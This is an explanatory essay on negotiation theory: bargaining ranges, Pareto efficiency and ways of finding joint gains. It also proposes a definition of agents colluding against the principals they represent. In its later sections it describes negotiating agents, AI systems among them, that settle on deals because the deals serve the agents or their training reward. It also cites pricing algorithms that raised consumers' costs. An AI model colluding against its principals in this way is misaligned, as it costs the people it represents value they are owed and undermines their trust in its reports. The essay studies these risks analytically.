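# Telling the search for joint gains from collusion when agents negotiate for others

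## Principals, agents and the value of a deal

Negotiation is discussion between parties with different interests, aimed at finding terms they will all accept. Negotiators often act for someone else. Lawyers settle lawsuits for clients, union officers bargain over wages for members, estate agents sell houses for owners, and an AI system can do the same work for a firm or a shopper. The negotiator, human or AI, is the agent, and the person or organisation they represent is the principal. The principal gives the agent a mandate, which is the range of terms the agent may accept, such as any price up to $50,000 with delivery before the end of June.

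Two agents who get on well can do their principals a lot of good. If each tells the other what matters most to their side, they may find terms that neither principal had thought of. But good relations can also lead agents to collude against their principals. Roughly, this happens when the agents jointly settle on a deal that suits them although another available deal would have been better for both principals. The principals are usually absent from the talks and see little besides the contract, so to judge what their agents have done, they first need a way to work out what the contract is worth to each side. Negotiation theory has a few terms for this.

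### What each side could have without a deal

Suppose the owner of a bakery sends an agent to buy an oven from one maker. Another maker has offered her a similar oven for $100,000, but it would arrive a month later, which would cost her $5,000 in lost sales. Buying that oven is her best alternative, the best she can do if her agent reaches no deal. Negotiators often call this a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", a phrase from Roger Fisher and William Ury's 1981 handbook *Getting to Yes*. Her reservation value is the worst price that she would still prefer to her best alternative. Here it is just under $105,000, because the late oven would cost her $105,000 in total.

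The ovenmaker has a limit too. If another customer will pay $90,000, the maker will want more than that. Every price between $90,000 and $105,000 therefore leaves both sides better off than they would be without a deal. These prices make up the bargaining range, which many textbooks call the zone of possible agreement. If the other customer had offered $108,000, there would be no range, because no price would suit both the maker and the bakery. Adding a second issue can still create a range. If the maker can train the bakery's staff at a cost of $1,000, and the training is worth $6,000 to the owner, she would pay up to $111,000 for the oven and training together, and the maker would accept anything above $109,000.

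The mandate differs from all of these and can fit them badly. An owner who tells her agent to pay "anything up to $110,000" for the oven alone has authorised deals that leave her worse off than buying from the rival, so the agent can harm her while following instructions.

### Dividing value and creating it

As long as price is the only issue, every dollar the bakery saves is a dollar the maker loses. The two sides together gain $15,000 by trading at any price in the range, and the agents' negotiation determines only each side's share.

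In the standard story about doing better than this, two sisters quarrel over the only orange in the house and agree to cut it in half. One squeezes the juice from her half and throws away the peel. The other grates the peel of her half for scones and throws away the juice. If either had asked why the other wanted the orange, one could have had all the juice and the other all the peel. O'Reilly tells this version in *Truth 4. Win–win, win–lose, and lose–lose negotiations*, a chapter of a handbook on negotiation. Rowe (2004) remarks in teaching notes at MIT that many versions exist.

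Teachers often credit the story of the orange to Mary Parker Follett, an American social reformer who lectured to business managers in the 1920s, but her own example was a window. In *Constructive Conflict*, Follett (1925) recalled sitting in a small room of the Harvard Library when another reader wanted the window open and she wanted it shut. They opened a window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. This satisfied them both, because he only wanted more air and she only wanted to keep the north wind off her.

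Follett used the case to distinguish three ways of dealing with conflict. In domination, one side wins. In compromise, each side gives something up so that work can go on. In integration, the parties find a solution that meets both sides' desires without either sacrificing anything. Halving the orange and opening the window halfway are both compromises.

Follett complained that people who expect to compromise ask for more than they want, and so hide what they want. In a wage dispute in Massachusetts, where the lowest-paid women in the industry earned about $8 or $9 a week, two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Follett wrote that the employers learned nothing from this about what the women thought they ought to have. The representatives were the women's agents, and their opening demand hid their principals' real wishes from the employers, who needed to know them to propose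 something better.

She did not think integration was always possible. Cohen's history of the idea, *A Labor Theory of Negotiation* (2020), quotes her on two men who want to marry the same woman and two sons who both want the old family home. Likewise, if both sisters want the juice from the orange, they can only divide it.

Most negotiation courses now use vocabulary from Richard Walton and Robert McKersie's *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965), which calls bargaining over a fixed total distributive and bargaining that can enlarge the total integrative. As Cohen explains, the book also divides agenda items into "issues", which have a fixed total value that the parties can share in various proportions, and "problems", which contain possibilities for more or less value to both. Wages are mostly an issue. Job security can be a problem, because a union that cares most about security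 and a management that cares most about flexibility may find an arrangement that serves both better than the present one. Walton and McKersie also described a separate process in which a group bargains with its own negotiator to bring their aims into line, so the leading theory in 1965 already allowed that a negotiator might not want what the people he represents want.

Creating value still leaves the question of how to divide it. Cohen quotes the legal scholar Russell Korobkin, who retold the library story in 2002 to make this point. The open window next door made both readers much better off than a fight or a half-open window would have. But one of them could have paid the other for agreeing to it and still come out ahead. The readers did not bargain over this extra benefit, but people in commerce usually do. A single contract will usually contain both a joint gain, meaning value that the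 deal creates for both principals, and a price that settles how much of that value each keeps.

Cohen's main argument is that part of Follett's thinking was lost as these ideas passed to the business schools. Follett thought that people revise what they want as they deal with one another, and she hoped that labour and management would come to share ends that neither had held before. Walton and McKersie started from what the parties already want, as did David Lax and James Sebenius, whose *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986) replaced "integration" with "creating value". Any table of payoffs belongs to this later tradition, since it takes what each principal wants as given. That simplification is fair for a contract over machinery but less so for a marriage or a merger, where the talks may change what the parties want.

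### Comparing one deal with another

Economists compare outcomes using a standard named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one principal better off and neither worse off. A deal is Pareto-efficient if no available deal is a Pareto improvement on it. Cutting the orange in half is not efficient, because giving one sister the juice and the other the peel is better for both.

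The standard is attractive because it compares each principal's result under one deal only with the same principal's result under another, never one person's satisfaction with another's. It runs into trouble when one side gains a lot and the other loses a little. Walton and McKersie thought that negotiators then have to compare gains and losses between the two sides, a comparison they called "difficult but essential". Lax and Sebenius used money as the measure. In their example, a negotiator who cares about prestige should ask how much he would pay to have it. Pricing every term of a contract this way makes it possible to add up what the deal is worth to each principal in dollars.

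An efficient deal can still be unfair. If both sisters want juice, giving all of it to one of them is Pareto-efficient, since any other division would leave her with less. A Pareto improvement on "no deal" can also start from an unfair position. Lax and Sebenius count differences in how badly people need money now, or how much risk they can bear, as sources of joint gain. Cohen replies that such differences often come from differences in wealth, so the joint gain may depend on one side being poor. Her objection is sound, but it is about fairness between the principals, and an agent could exploit the other side's poverty while being completely loyal to his own principal.

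### A buyer, a supplier and five deals

In an invented case slightly more complex than the oven example, a buyer and a supplier of equipment each send an agent to settle the price, the delivery date and the length of the contract. The buyer cares most about early delivery, and the supplier cares most about a long contract. The table shows what each outcome is worth to each principal, in thousands of dollars, counting everything that principal cares about. The "no deal" figures are the values of each principal's best alternative to a deal, and game theorists call the pair the disagreement point.

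| Outcome | Terms | Buyer | Supplier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | Each principal takes its best alternative | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Deal A | An even split on every issue | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Deal B | Each side gives way on what it values less: early delivery, long contract | 65 | 55 | 120 |
| Deal C | Deal A plus a clause that prolongs both agents' own engagements | 48 | 38 | 86 |
| Deal D | Deal B with the price moved 23 in the supplier's favour | 42 | 78 | 120 |
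| Deal E | Slow delivery at a high price | 32 | 70 | 102 |

A deal lies in the bargaining range if it is worth more than 40 to the buyer and more than 30 to the supplier, as deals A, B, C and D all are. Deal A, the result of meeting in the middle, is worth 10 more to each principal than no deal. Deal B is worth another 15 to each, so moving from A to B is a Pareto improvement and a joint gain. As in the orange example, where one side wants the juice and the other the peel, the gain comes from giving one side early delivery and the other a long contract.

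Going from B to D moves 23 from the buyer to the supplier and leaves the total at 120. If a dollar on the price is worth a dollar to each side, the agents can reach any pair of payoffs of the form (65 − *t*, 55 + *t*) by changing the price of deal B by *t*. The payoffs stay inside the bargaining range as long as *t* is between −25 and 25. If, in addition, no terms yield a total above 120, all of these deals are Pareto-efficient, because a Pareto improvement would have to raise the total. B is the even-handed deal, but it is no more efficient than D.

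Three of the deals ought to make a principal look twice.

- Deal C beats having no deal, but both principals would have been better off by 2 with the same contract minus the clause, and the clause benefits only the agents.
- Deal D is as efficient as B, yet the buyer comes away with just 2 more than its best alternative while the supplier gains 48.
- Deal E is worth 8 less to the buyer than walking away, although its total is higher than that of A.

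The supplier does well out of deal E, getting 70 compared with 55 in deal B. But deal D is better than E for both sides, by 10 for the buyer and 8 for the supplier.

The size of the principals' losses is no guide to their agents' motives. Each principal loses 2 from the clause in deal C, which serves the agents, but 15 from an even split in place of deal B. Two conscientious agents could arrive at that split by keeping quiet about their priorities, as cautious negotiators often do, and so could two agents who wanted to finish quickly. The agents behind deal C may sincerely believe that the contract needs their supervision. Deal D may be the work of an able agent for the supplier, or of a buyer's agent with a reason to give way. In deal E the buyer's agent may have been disloyal or may have misjudged what a late delivery would cost.

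The reader of the table also knows far more than either principal would. The buyer's managers have a signed contract, a rough idea of their own column and their agent's account of the talks. They do not have the supplier's column or a list of the deals that the agents passed over. How could they tell from this which kind of cooperation produced the deal?

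## How negotiating agents find deals that are better for both sides

To judge whether two agents cooperated for their principals, it helps to know what loyal agents would have tried to do. In the equipment case, they would have looked for deal B instead of stopping at the even split. Most joint gains, including the one in deal B, come from some difference between the principals, and agents can find them without telling each other everything.

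### Trading on different priorities

AI researchers often train and test negotiating systems on a game called Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide a few objects. Each player knows what the objects are worth to itself but not to the other, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, trained a language model on this game and five other negotiations by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it does more of what earned a high score. The score counted only the model's own points, with a discount for long conversations. Its partner was a copy of the model without this training.

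In one scenario the players divide three books, a hat and two balls. The model in training gets 2 points for each book or ball and nothing for the hat. Its partner gets 6 for the hat, 2 for each ball and nothing for the books. Either player would score 10 by taking everything.

Someone who wanted to be even-handed, and did not ask about preferences, would split everything in half, which is worth 5 points to each player. Since a hat can't be halved, the nearest real equivalent is to give each player one book and one ball, then toss a coin to decide who gets the hat and who gets the third book. Each player still averages 5 points. An efficient split gives the model all the books and the partner the hat, so each player has 6 points before the balls are divided.

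| Split | Model in training | Partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of everything | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Model: books and both balls. Partner: hat | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Model: books and one ball. Partner: hat and one ball | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Model: books. Partner: hat and both balls | 6 | 10 | 16 |

The three splits that total 16 are the only Pareto-efficient ways to divide whole objects, because any book given to the partner or hat given to the model is wasted. These splits differ only in who gets the balls. A ball is worth 2 to both players, so giving it to one instead of the other shifts points between them without adding any, as the difference in price did between deals B and D.

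Before training, the players proposed efficient splits but failed to agree on one. The model said that the hat was worth nothing to it and offered to trade it for the books and both balls, which would have given the model 10 points and its partner 6. The partner countered with a split that reversed those scores. They spent the rest of an 11-turn conversation recalculating scores and losing track of whose share was whose, and ended with no deal. After training, the model asked what the partner wanted and learned that the partner could do without the books if it got the hat and at least one ball. The model proposed the 8–8 split, and the partner accepted, ending the talks in four turns.

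Jiang and colleagues picked this scenario as an illustration, but they found a similar pattern when they had another language model classify 300 matched pairs of conversations. Over training, the share of conversations with trades of one kind of object for another rose from 72.3% to 80.3%. The model disclosed what its objects were worth to it less often (down from 71.3% to 57.0%) and used what the partner had told it more often (up from 82.7% to 91.3%). Somebody has to reveal preferences for a trade like this to happen, but one side can do most of the revealing. The partner lost nothing by being open here, though a greedier model could have used the same information to hold out for both balls.

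### Other sources of joint gain

*Searching for Joint Gains in Automated Negotiations* (Vo and Padgham, 2007) lists several methods for improving a deal for everyone. One is trading priorities, often called logrolling. Another is identifying issues on which the parties don't conflict. Suppose the bakery's owner wants her oven installed on a Monday, when the shop is shut, and the maker's fitters are free on Mondays. If each agent assumes that the other will want something in return for agreeing, both may avoid mentioning Monday and compromise on a Wednesday that suits nobody. If either agent said what it wanted, both sides could gain without conceding anything.

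Agents can also add an issue, such as the staff training in the oven example. The new issue can be something neither side thought of as part of the sale, such as letting the maker bring prospective customers to see the oven at work. It increases the total only if one principal gains more from it than the other loses. The clause in deal C was also an added issue, but it served only the agents.

When one principal needs money sooner than the other, both can gain from changing the payment date. Suppose a buyer owes a supplier $100,000 in a year. The buyer can borrow at 4% and the supplier at 12%. Paying about $96,150 today would cost the buyer the same as paying $100,000 in a year, because it could borrow $96,150 now and owe about $100,000 then. By the same reasoning, the supplier should prefer anything above about $89,300 today to the later payment. If the buyer pays $93,000 now, it is about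 $3,150 better off and the supplier about $3,700 better off.

Differences in risk tolerance can create gains in much the same way. Suppose a small ovenmaker has a large order from a supermarket chain, and there is an even chance that steel prices will either add $40,000 to its costs or add nothing. A $40,000 loss could ruin the maker, so it would give up as much as $26,000 to be rid of the risk, although the average cost is only $20,000. The chain would hardly notice the money and would take on the risk for $21,000. If the chain agrees to cover any increase for a price cut of $23,500, each side is $2,500 better off by its own reckoning. The expected cost of the steel stays the same, and the gain comes from moving the risk to the party that minds it less. Parties who disagree about the future can also bet on it, but whether such a bet benefits both depends on what they would think if they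 had all the facts.

### Why a price only moves value

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, give this distinction between moving value and creating it a simple mathematical form. Their paper introduces AgenticPay, a set of 160 test negotiations in which AI agents buy and sell goods, meals, taxi rides and flat rentals. With a single term besides the price, their definitions come to this:

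- Buyer's value = *V* − *p* + *bT*
- Seller's value = *p* − *C* + *sT*
- Joint value = *V* − *C* + (*b* + *s*)*T*

Here *V* is the most the buyer would pay for the bare product, *C* is the seller's cost, *p* is the price, and *T* is the other term, such as the length of a lease in months. One more month is worth *b* to the buyer and *s* to the seller, and either number is negative if the month is a burden to that side. The price is subtracted from the buyer's gain and added to the seller's, so it cancels out of the joint value, but *T* remains unless *b* and *s* add up to zero.

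Suppose each extra month on a lease costs a tenant $20 in lost flexibility and saves the landlord $50 in finding new tenants. Each extra month then adds $30 of joint value, so the best lease is the longest one allowed. If the limits are 6 and 24 months, moving from the shortest to the longest costs the tenant $360 and gains the landlord $900. No tenant would accept that on its own, but a total rent reduction between $360 and $900 makes both of them better off. So the price still helps create value, because one side can use it to pay the other for accepting a term that raises the total. The balls in Deal or No Deal correspond to a term with *b* = −*s*, which behaves like a second price.

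When a term is a choice from a list, such as a return policy, the rule is to add the two sides' values for each option and choose the option with the highest sum. In the model, a dollar is worth the same to buyer and seller. The model has no dates or uncertainty, so gains from patience or risk would have to be added as extra terms. AgenticPay also counts a deal as valid only if neither side's value is negative. Joint gains can be hard to find even when they exist. The best AI model that Liu and colleagues tested scored 42.3 out of 100 on a measure that rewards high joint value.

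### A single draft that both sides amend

Liu and colleagues can calculate the best contract because they set both sides' preferences, but an agent knows at most its own principal's. Negotiation researchers have devised procedures that find better deals without knowing both sides' preferences, and a simplified version of the equipment case is enough to test them. Suppose the agents must settle only two issues, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Delivery runs from 0 for the latest date to 1 for the earliest, and contract length from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest. Early delivery makes up three quarters of the buyer's score, and a short contract makes up one quarter. A long contract makes up three quarters of the supplier's score, and late delivery makes up one quarter. Meeting in the middle on both issues gives each principal 0.5, while combining the earliest delivery with the longest contract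 gives each 0.75.

The least technical procedure is for everyone to work on one draft instead of exchanging rival proposals. Someone, preferably a neutral person, writes a first version that commits neither side. Each side says what is wrong with it, the drafter revises it, and they repeat this until nobody can improve it for one side without hurting the other. The parties accept or reject the draft only after that. Fisher and Ury recommend this procedure in *Getting to Yes*, and report that American mediators used it between Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978, going through about 23 drafts in 13 days.

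Agents who start from the middle and take the issues one at a time won't reach a better deal. Moving to the earliest delivery date alone raises the buyer's score to 0.875 and cuts the supplier's to 0.375, so the supplier's agent objects. The buyer's agent objects to the longest contract for the same reason. Someone has to propose the two changes together.

In this procedure, an agent's objections reveal what its principal cares about but not the principal's reservation value. The agent can refuse any change, so as long as it accepts only those that leave its principal no worse off, the final text cannot be worse for the principal than the first draft. It can still be a bad deal if the first draft favored the other side too heavily, since that side has no reason to accept an amendment that gives back some of what it started with.

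### Trading off without conceding

Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (2002), in *Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations*, designed a procedure for software agents that bargain directly, with no mediator. They had in mind services such as the management of telecommunications networks, where a provider and a customer must agree on price, timing, quality and penalties. Neither program knows the other side's preferences or reservation values. When the other side has not accepted its last offer, a program can look for a new one in two steps:

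1. It finds the contracts that are worth exactly as much to its own principal as its last offer.
2. From these, it picks the one most similar to the other side's last offer.

The second step is a guess that the other side is more likely to accept a contract that resembles its own last offer, since it would presumably accept that offer. A purely selfish agent has reason to follow the procedure, since it loses nothing by doing so and makes agreement more likely.

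Suppose the agents in the two-issue example measure similarity by adding up the distances on each issue. (Faratin and colleagues use a more elaborate measure that can give some features more weight than others.) The negotiation might then go as follows.

| Offer | Delivery | Contract length | Buyer's score | Supplier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent opens | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
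| Supplier's agent opens | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Buyer's agent trades off | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Supplier's agent trades off | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Each lowers its demand by 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The buyer's agent offers the contract length that the supplier asked for and asks for the earliest delivery in return. This is worth as much to the buyer as the opening offer, but three times as much to the supplier. The supplier's agent then makes the same kind of trade. After that, neither can get closer without giving something up, so each switches to a separate rule and concedes according to the time left, the resources it has used and the other side's behaviour. A small concession from each is enough for them to reach the best available deal, without either having stated its priorities.

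The offers do leak some information, because an attentive opponent can compare several that are equally good for the buyer and see which trade-offs the buyer will accept. But the agent never states its principal's limit, and the first step of the search protects the principal because each offer is worth as much to the principal as the one before. Since conceding is a separate decision, a principal could also let its agent make trade-offs freely but require approval for any concession.

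The guess in the second step can be wrong. If the supplier's agent had asked for late delivery only as a bargaining chip, its offer would have been a poor guide to what the supplier wanted. Faratin and colleagues also point out that the outcome depends on where the offers start, so a seller who asks for £40 should do better than one who asks for £20. An agent bargaining with such a program has a reason to open with the kind of inflated demand Follett complained about.

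### Moving in directions that both sides prefer

A mediator can ask the parties about their preferences instead of guessing them. *How to Select Fair Improving Directions in a Negotiation Model* (Ehtamo, Verkama and Hämäläinen, 1999) presents a procedure for two parties negotiating over issues that vary continuously, such as prices, dates and quantities. *Searching for Joint Gains in Multi-Party Negotiations* (Ehtamo, Kettunen and Hämäläinen, 2001) does the same for larger groups. The mediator starts from an initial contract and asks each party to make simple comparisons. A later presentation of the approach, *Method of Improving Directions* (Ehtamo, Kettunen and Hämäläinen, 2002), gives the example of asking which of two alternatives a party prefers. The mediator uses the answers to find a change that every party would welcome, revises the contract in that direction and repeats the process.

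In the two-issue example, the mediator might begin with a draft in the middle of both ranges. Moving delivery a small distance *d* towards the earliest date raises the buyer's score by 0.75*d* and lowers the supplier's by 0.25*d*. Lengthening the contract by *d* raises the supplier's score by 0.75*d* and lowers the buyer's by 0.25*d*. Making both changes raises each score by 0.5*d*, so the mediator repeats them until the draft reaches the earliest delivery and the longest contract, where each principal scores 0.75.

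The idea works with any number of continuous issues. At any contract, each principal's score rises fastest in one direction, and a small enough step improves the deal for both if it is less than 90 degrees from both directions. Such a step exists unless the two directions are exactly opposite, in which case the parties disagree about every small change and, under fairly general assumptions, the deal is Pareto-efficient. The method is less suited to objects like the hat, which cannot change hands a little at a time.

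Here the parties reveal their answers to the comparisons without writing down a complete set of preferences. A mediator who keeps the answers private can find the trade while each side learns only what it can infer from the drafts about the other's priorities. The draft changes only when both sides prefer the change, which protects each principal. As with the single draft, the starting point strongly affects how the gains are divided, and it can even be a contract the parties have already signed.

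All these procedures improve the deal by the standards of whoever judges the offers. If the mediator asks the agents to compare drafts, and both prefer the one with a clause that extends their own engagements, the search will lead to that clause as readily as to early delivery. Principals could avoid this by comparing the drafts themselves, but they would then be doing part of the work they hired an agent to do.

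### Getting more by taking more

An agent can get steadily better results for its principal without finding any joint gains. One game Jiang and colleagues used is a sale in which only the price is negotiable. After training, their model split the difference with the buyer in 8.7% of conversations, down from 31.0%. That may be good selling, but once a sale is going to happen, a higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller.

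In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) measured how much of a trained seller's improvement comes at the buyer's expense. They trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model, from 2.3 billion to 31 billion effective parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to sell in negotiations over seven to ten issues. On some issues, such as price, the two sides wanted opposite things. On the others, each side had its own preferred option and its own view of how much the issue mattered, so each could concede on what mattered less to it in exchange for what mattered more. Training rewarded the seller for its own result and penalized it for failing to reach a deal. They tested every seller in the same 1,152 negotiations, against buyers played by Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, neither of which was used in training.

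The table shows each model's average change after training, counting only the negotiations that ended in a deal both before and after. Each side's result runs from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model. Tabacof and Joglekar used the "standard" rate for every model size.

| Seller's size and learning rate | Seller | Buyer | Joint |
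|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion, standard | +0.024 | 0.000 | +0.024 |
| 12 billion, standard | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| 31 billion, standard | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 12 billion, tripled | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31 billion, tripled | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |
| 2.3 billion, tenfold | +0.105 | −0.105 | 0.000 |

At the standard rate, the buyer lost 88% as much as the seller gained with the 12-billion model and 93% as much with the 31-billion one, and the change in joint value was too small to distinguish from zero. At the tripled rate, those figures fell to 55% and 48%, and joint value rose. But the buyers still did worse than against the untrained seller, so replacing it with the trained one was not a Pareto improvement. The 4.5-billion model at the standard rate improved its own result without hurting the buyer, though by far less. The 2.3-billion model trained at ten times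 the standard rate gained the most on the deals it closed, and all of that gain came out of the buyer's share.

These figures come from a single training run for each version, and Tabacof and Joglekar chose this breakdown after seeing their results. The joint column also adds two scales that may not be comparable, since a hundredth of the buyer's range could be worth more or less money than a hundredth of the seller's. They did not measure how close the deals were to Pareto-efficient. There is still fairly good evidence that the larger sellers gained mainly by taking from buyers, because a second breakdown supports this. Issues on which the two sides wanted opposite things, such as price, accounted for 75% to 81% of the gain at 12 and 31 billion.

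Part of the reason may be how the trained sellers opened. At the tripled rate, the 31-billion model named specific terms in its first message in 99.7% of negotiations, compared with 26.0% before training. If the buyers had accepted those terms unchanged, the seller would have scored 0.757, about 0.135 more than it scored in the deals it eventually made. Ambitious opening terms often move the final terms closer to them. But Tabacof and Joglekar cannot say that the openings caused the gains, and the 4.5-billion model also improved a great deal at the tripled rate while opening with terms only 20.7% of the time.

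In one test negotiation, over a car priced at $42,500, the buyer refused to go above $40,000. The trained seller accepted $40,000 on condition that the buyer also took an annual service plan and accessories. This trade helped both sides if the buyer wanted the plan and it cost the seller little to provide. If the buyer had no use for it, the seller was using the extras to recover what it had given up on the price. The seller's principal would see a good sale in either case. A firm using the 31-billion-parameter model would have seen its own result improve by about 0.08 at either learning rate, while its buyers lost 0.072 at one rate and 0.039 at the other.

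## What makes cooperation between agents collusion against their principals

Two agents who collude against their principals want something the principals don't, and each needs the other's help to get it. A seller trained to get as much as it can from buyers isn't colluding in this sense, because it is still working for its own principal. To describe collusion, a table of deals has to show what each deal is worth to the agents as well as to the buyer and the supplier.

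### Two games in one negotiation

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, model situations in which several principals each hand their decisions to an agent. In what they call a delegation game, the agents make all the choices, and every combination of choices gives each agent a payoff (the agent game) and each principal a separate payoff (the principal game).

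In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a road along the beach. Each car's software scores the motorway at 6 and the beach road at 2. If both cars choose the same road, each loses 3 points on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. The motorway scores higher whatever the other car does, so both cars take it and score 3 each. The passengers' own payoffs are 2 and 3. They would have been 4 and 6 if the first car had taken the beach road, which its passenger preferred anyway.

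We can do the same for the equipment case. Suppose each agent earns a fee of 1 for any deal, and the clause in deal C, which prolongs both agents' engagements, is worth another 2 to each. All figures are in thousands of dollars.

| Outcome | Buyer | Supplier | Buyer's agent | Supplier's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 40 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Deal A | 50 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Deal B | 65 | 55 | 1 | 1 |
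| Deal C | 48 | 38 | 3 | 3 |

Both agents prefer C to the other deals, and both principals prefer either of the others to C. Write *v* for a principal's payoff and *u* for an agent's. Two agents collude against their principals when they jointly settle on a deal *x* because it suits them, although they could have signed a deal *y* such that

- both principals would have had more: *v*₁(*y*) > *v*₁(*x*) and *v*₂(*y*) > *v*₂(*x*)
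- both agents would have had less: *u*₁(*y*) < *u*₁(*x*) and *u*₂(*y*) < *u*₂(*x*)

If *x* is deal C, *y* can be either A or B. This definition combines Sourbut and colleagues' two sets of payoffs with the Pareto comparison, and is not their own.

Deal C has to be compared with another deal. It is better than no deal, so a principal who compares it only with no deal will find nothing wrong with it.

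For the deal to be collusion, the agents must also have chosen it because it benefits them. The 2 that each gets from the clause is a side benefit, meaning a benefit to the agent that the principal did not intend. If the agents would have written the clause even without this gain, perhaps because they overestimated the need for supervision, they made a mistake. If they would have left it out, they colluded, even if they had convinced themselves that the contract needed their supervision. People easily come to believe what benefits them, so a definition that excused every sincere agent would excuse most agents who collude.

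Finally, collusion requires the agents to agree on the deal together. If the buyer's agent slips the clause into the contract and the supplier's agent fails to notice, he has deceived her as well as his principal.

An AI agent may have no fee and no wish for a longer engagement, but its preferences can still count as its payoff. Sourbut and colleagues treat an artificial agent's utility as the preferences its behaviour embodies, without supposing that it has any wellbeing. For a negotiating system, these preferences come from whatever its training or instructions reward. Jiang and colleagues, for example, discounted their model's score for long conversations, so a quick mediocre deal could score higher than a slow good one, whatever the principal would have preferred. An AI system's instructions may also favour its maker, in which case a clause that renews the maker's subscription is a side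 benefit, just as a longer engagement is for a human agent. The definition requires only each agent's order of preference between two deals, so nobody has to measure a program's satisfaction with either.

### Control, cooperation and why more of one can hurt

Sourbut and colleagues divide the ways a delegation game can go wrong into problems of control, between an agent and its own principal, and problems of cooperation, between the agents. Either kind can be a failure of alignment, when the parties want different things, or of capabilities, when an agent or a group of agents is not good enough at getting what it wants. They measure each of the four combinations on a scale from 0 to 1.

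In their worked example, Sourbut and colleagues measure an agent's alignment with its principal by shifting and stretching each list of payoffs to run from −1 to 1, finding the outcome on which the two differ most, and subtracting half of that difference from 1. The first car scores 1/3 and the second 5/6. In the equipment table, the buyer's payoffs become −1, −0.2, 1 and −0.36, and those of its agent become −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1. The largest difference is 1.36, on deal C, so the agent's alignment is 0.32. The supplier's agent scores the same. Without the "no deal" row both scores would be 0, so the agents score above 0 only because they share their principals' view that some deal is better than none.

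The agents have identical payoffs, so their interests are perfectly aligned. A principal watching them would see two people who agree easily.

Several of the paper's results show that principals need both control and cooperation. Agents who want exactly what their principals want and respond perfectly to each other can still lose nearly all of the available value in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does. If these agents are also perfectly able to cooperate, the outcome is Pareto-efficient for the principals. It may not have the highest total value, because the agents may weigh one side's gains more heavily than the principals would.

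For agents who are less than perfect, Sourbut and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best available. In outline, it is

loss to principals ≤ misalignment + loss to agents + correction for scale

The misalignment term adds up how far each agent is from perfect alignment, weighted by how much its principal has at stake. The loss to agents is the value they miss, by their own standards, through individual mistakes and failures to cooperate. The correction covers cases where agents and principals weigh the two sides differently. Better cooperation reduces the loss to agents but does not change the misalignment term.

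They also generated random games, 25 at each step with about ten outcomes each, and varied one measure while holding the others at 0.9. The principals' average payoff rose with every measure, and alignment mattered more than capabilities. In the car example, cooperation benefits the passengers overall even though one agent is poorly aligned. If the cars agreed to take different roads, their combined score would rise from 6 to 8, and the passengers' total would rise from 5 to either 6 or 10, depending on which car went where.

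An average over random games can hide particular games in which better cooperation hurts the principals, such as the equipment case. (This argument goes beyond what Sourbut and colleagues claim.) Proposing the clause is risky for an agent because a loyal counterpart might report the proposal. Two agents who barely know each other may therefore never mention the clause, and sign deal A. Agents who can read each other's wishes and rely on each other's promises will sign deal C, which leaves each principal 2 worse off than deal A. In the extreme case, an agent with an alignment of 0 ranks the deals in the reverse of its principal's order. If both agents are like this and have the same favourite deal, that deal is the one both principals like least, and perfect cooperation leads the agents to choose it.

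Commissions, the usual remedy for poor alignment, encourage agents to seek a larger total but do little here to stop them from taking some of it for themselves. If each principal pays its agent 5% of what the deal is worth to it, moving from A to B earns each agent another 0.75, so the agents have a reason to look for B. They also have a reason to add the clause to B. Each principal loses 2 from the clause, which lowers each agent's commission by 0.1, but each agent gains 2. At that rate, an agent would accept a clause that took up to 40 from its principal, although deal B is worth only 25 more to either principal than no deal.

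### Four cases that are not collusion against principals

Principals can lose from an agent's conduct, and agents can cooperate in harmful ways, without any collusion of this kind.

One agent may betray its principal while the other stays loyal. Suppose the supplier promises the buyer's agent a job next year, at no cost to itself, and he accepts deal D. D is as efficient as B, so no other deal would have been better for both principals. The supplier did well on the price and has no complaint, since its agent served it well, though not honestly. Now suppose the buyer's agent accepts deal E for the same promise. Both principals would have been better off with D, but the supplier's agent gains nothing from E and has only missed a better deal for her principal. The buyer should dismiss its agent in both cases, but a supplier who learned the facts would have no reason to suspect its own agent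 of disloyalty.

Two loyal agents may search badly. If they stopped at deal A because they didn't know that the principals' priorities differed, they gained nothing by it, since deal B pays them the same fee. But suppose they did know, and agreed to split everything down the middle because working out the terms of B would take another week, which each agent values at 0.5. Deal A then leaves each agent 0.5 better off than B would, so it meets the definition of collusion. The principals couldn't tell from the contract which of the two had happened.

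Both principals may gain at an outsider's expense. Suppose the supplier adds to deal B a promise not to sell the same equipment to the buyer's main competitor. The promise is worth 10 more to each principal and costs the competitor 30, so the total for all three falls by 10. Much of the literature on collusion between AI systems is about this kind of harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes German petrol stations that began using price-setting algorithms in 2017. An investigation found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competing stations. Drivers paid the higher margins, and the station owners, who were the algorithms' principals, profited.

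This case also shows that an "available" deal has to mean one that the agents may properly make. Otherwise, agents who signed plain deal B because the promise was illegal would seem to have left each principal 10 worse off.

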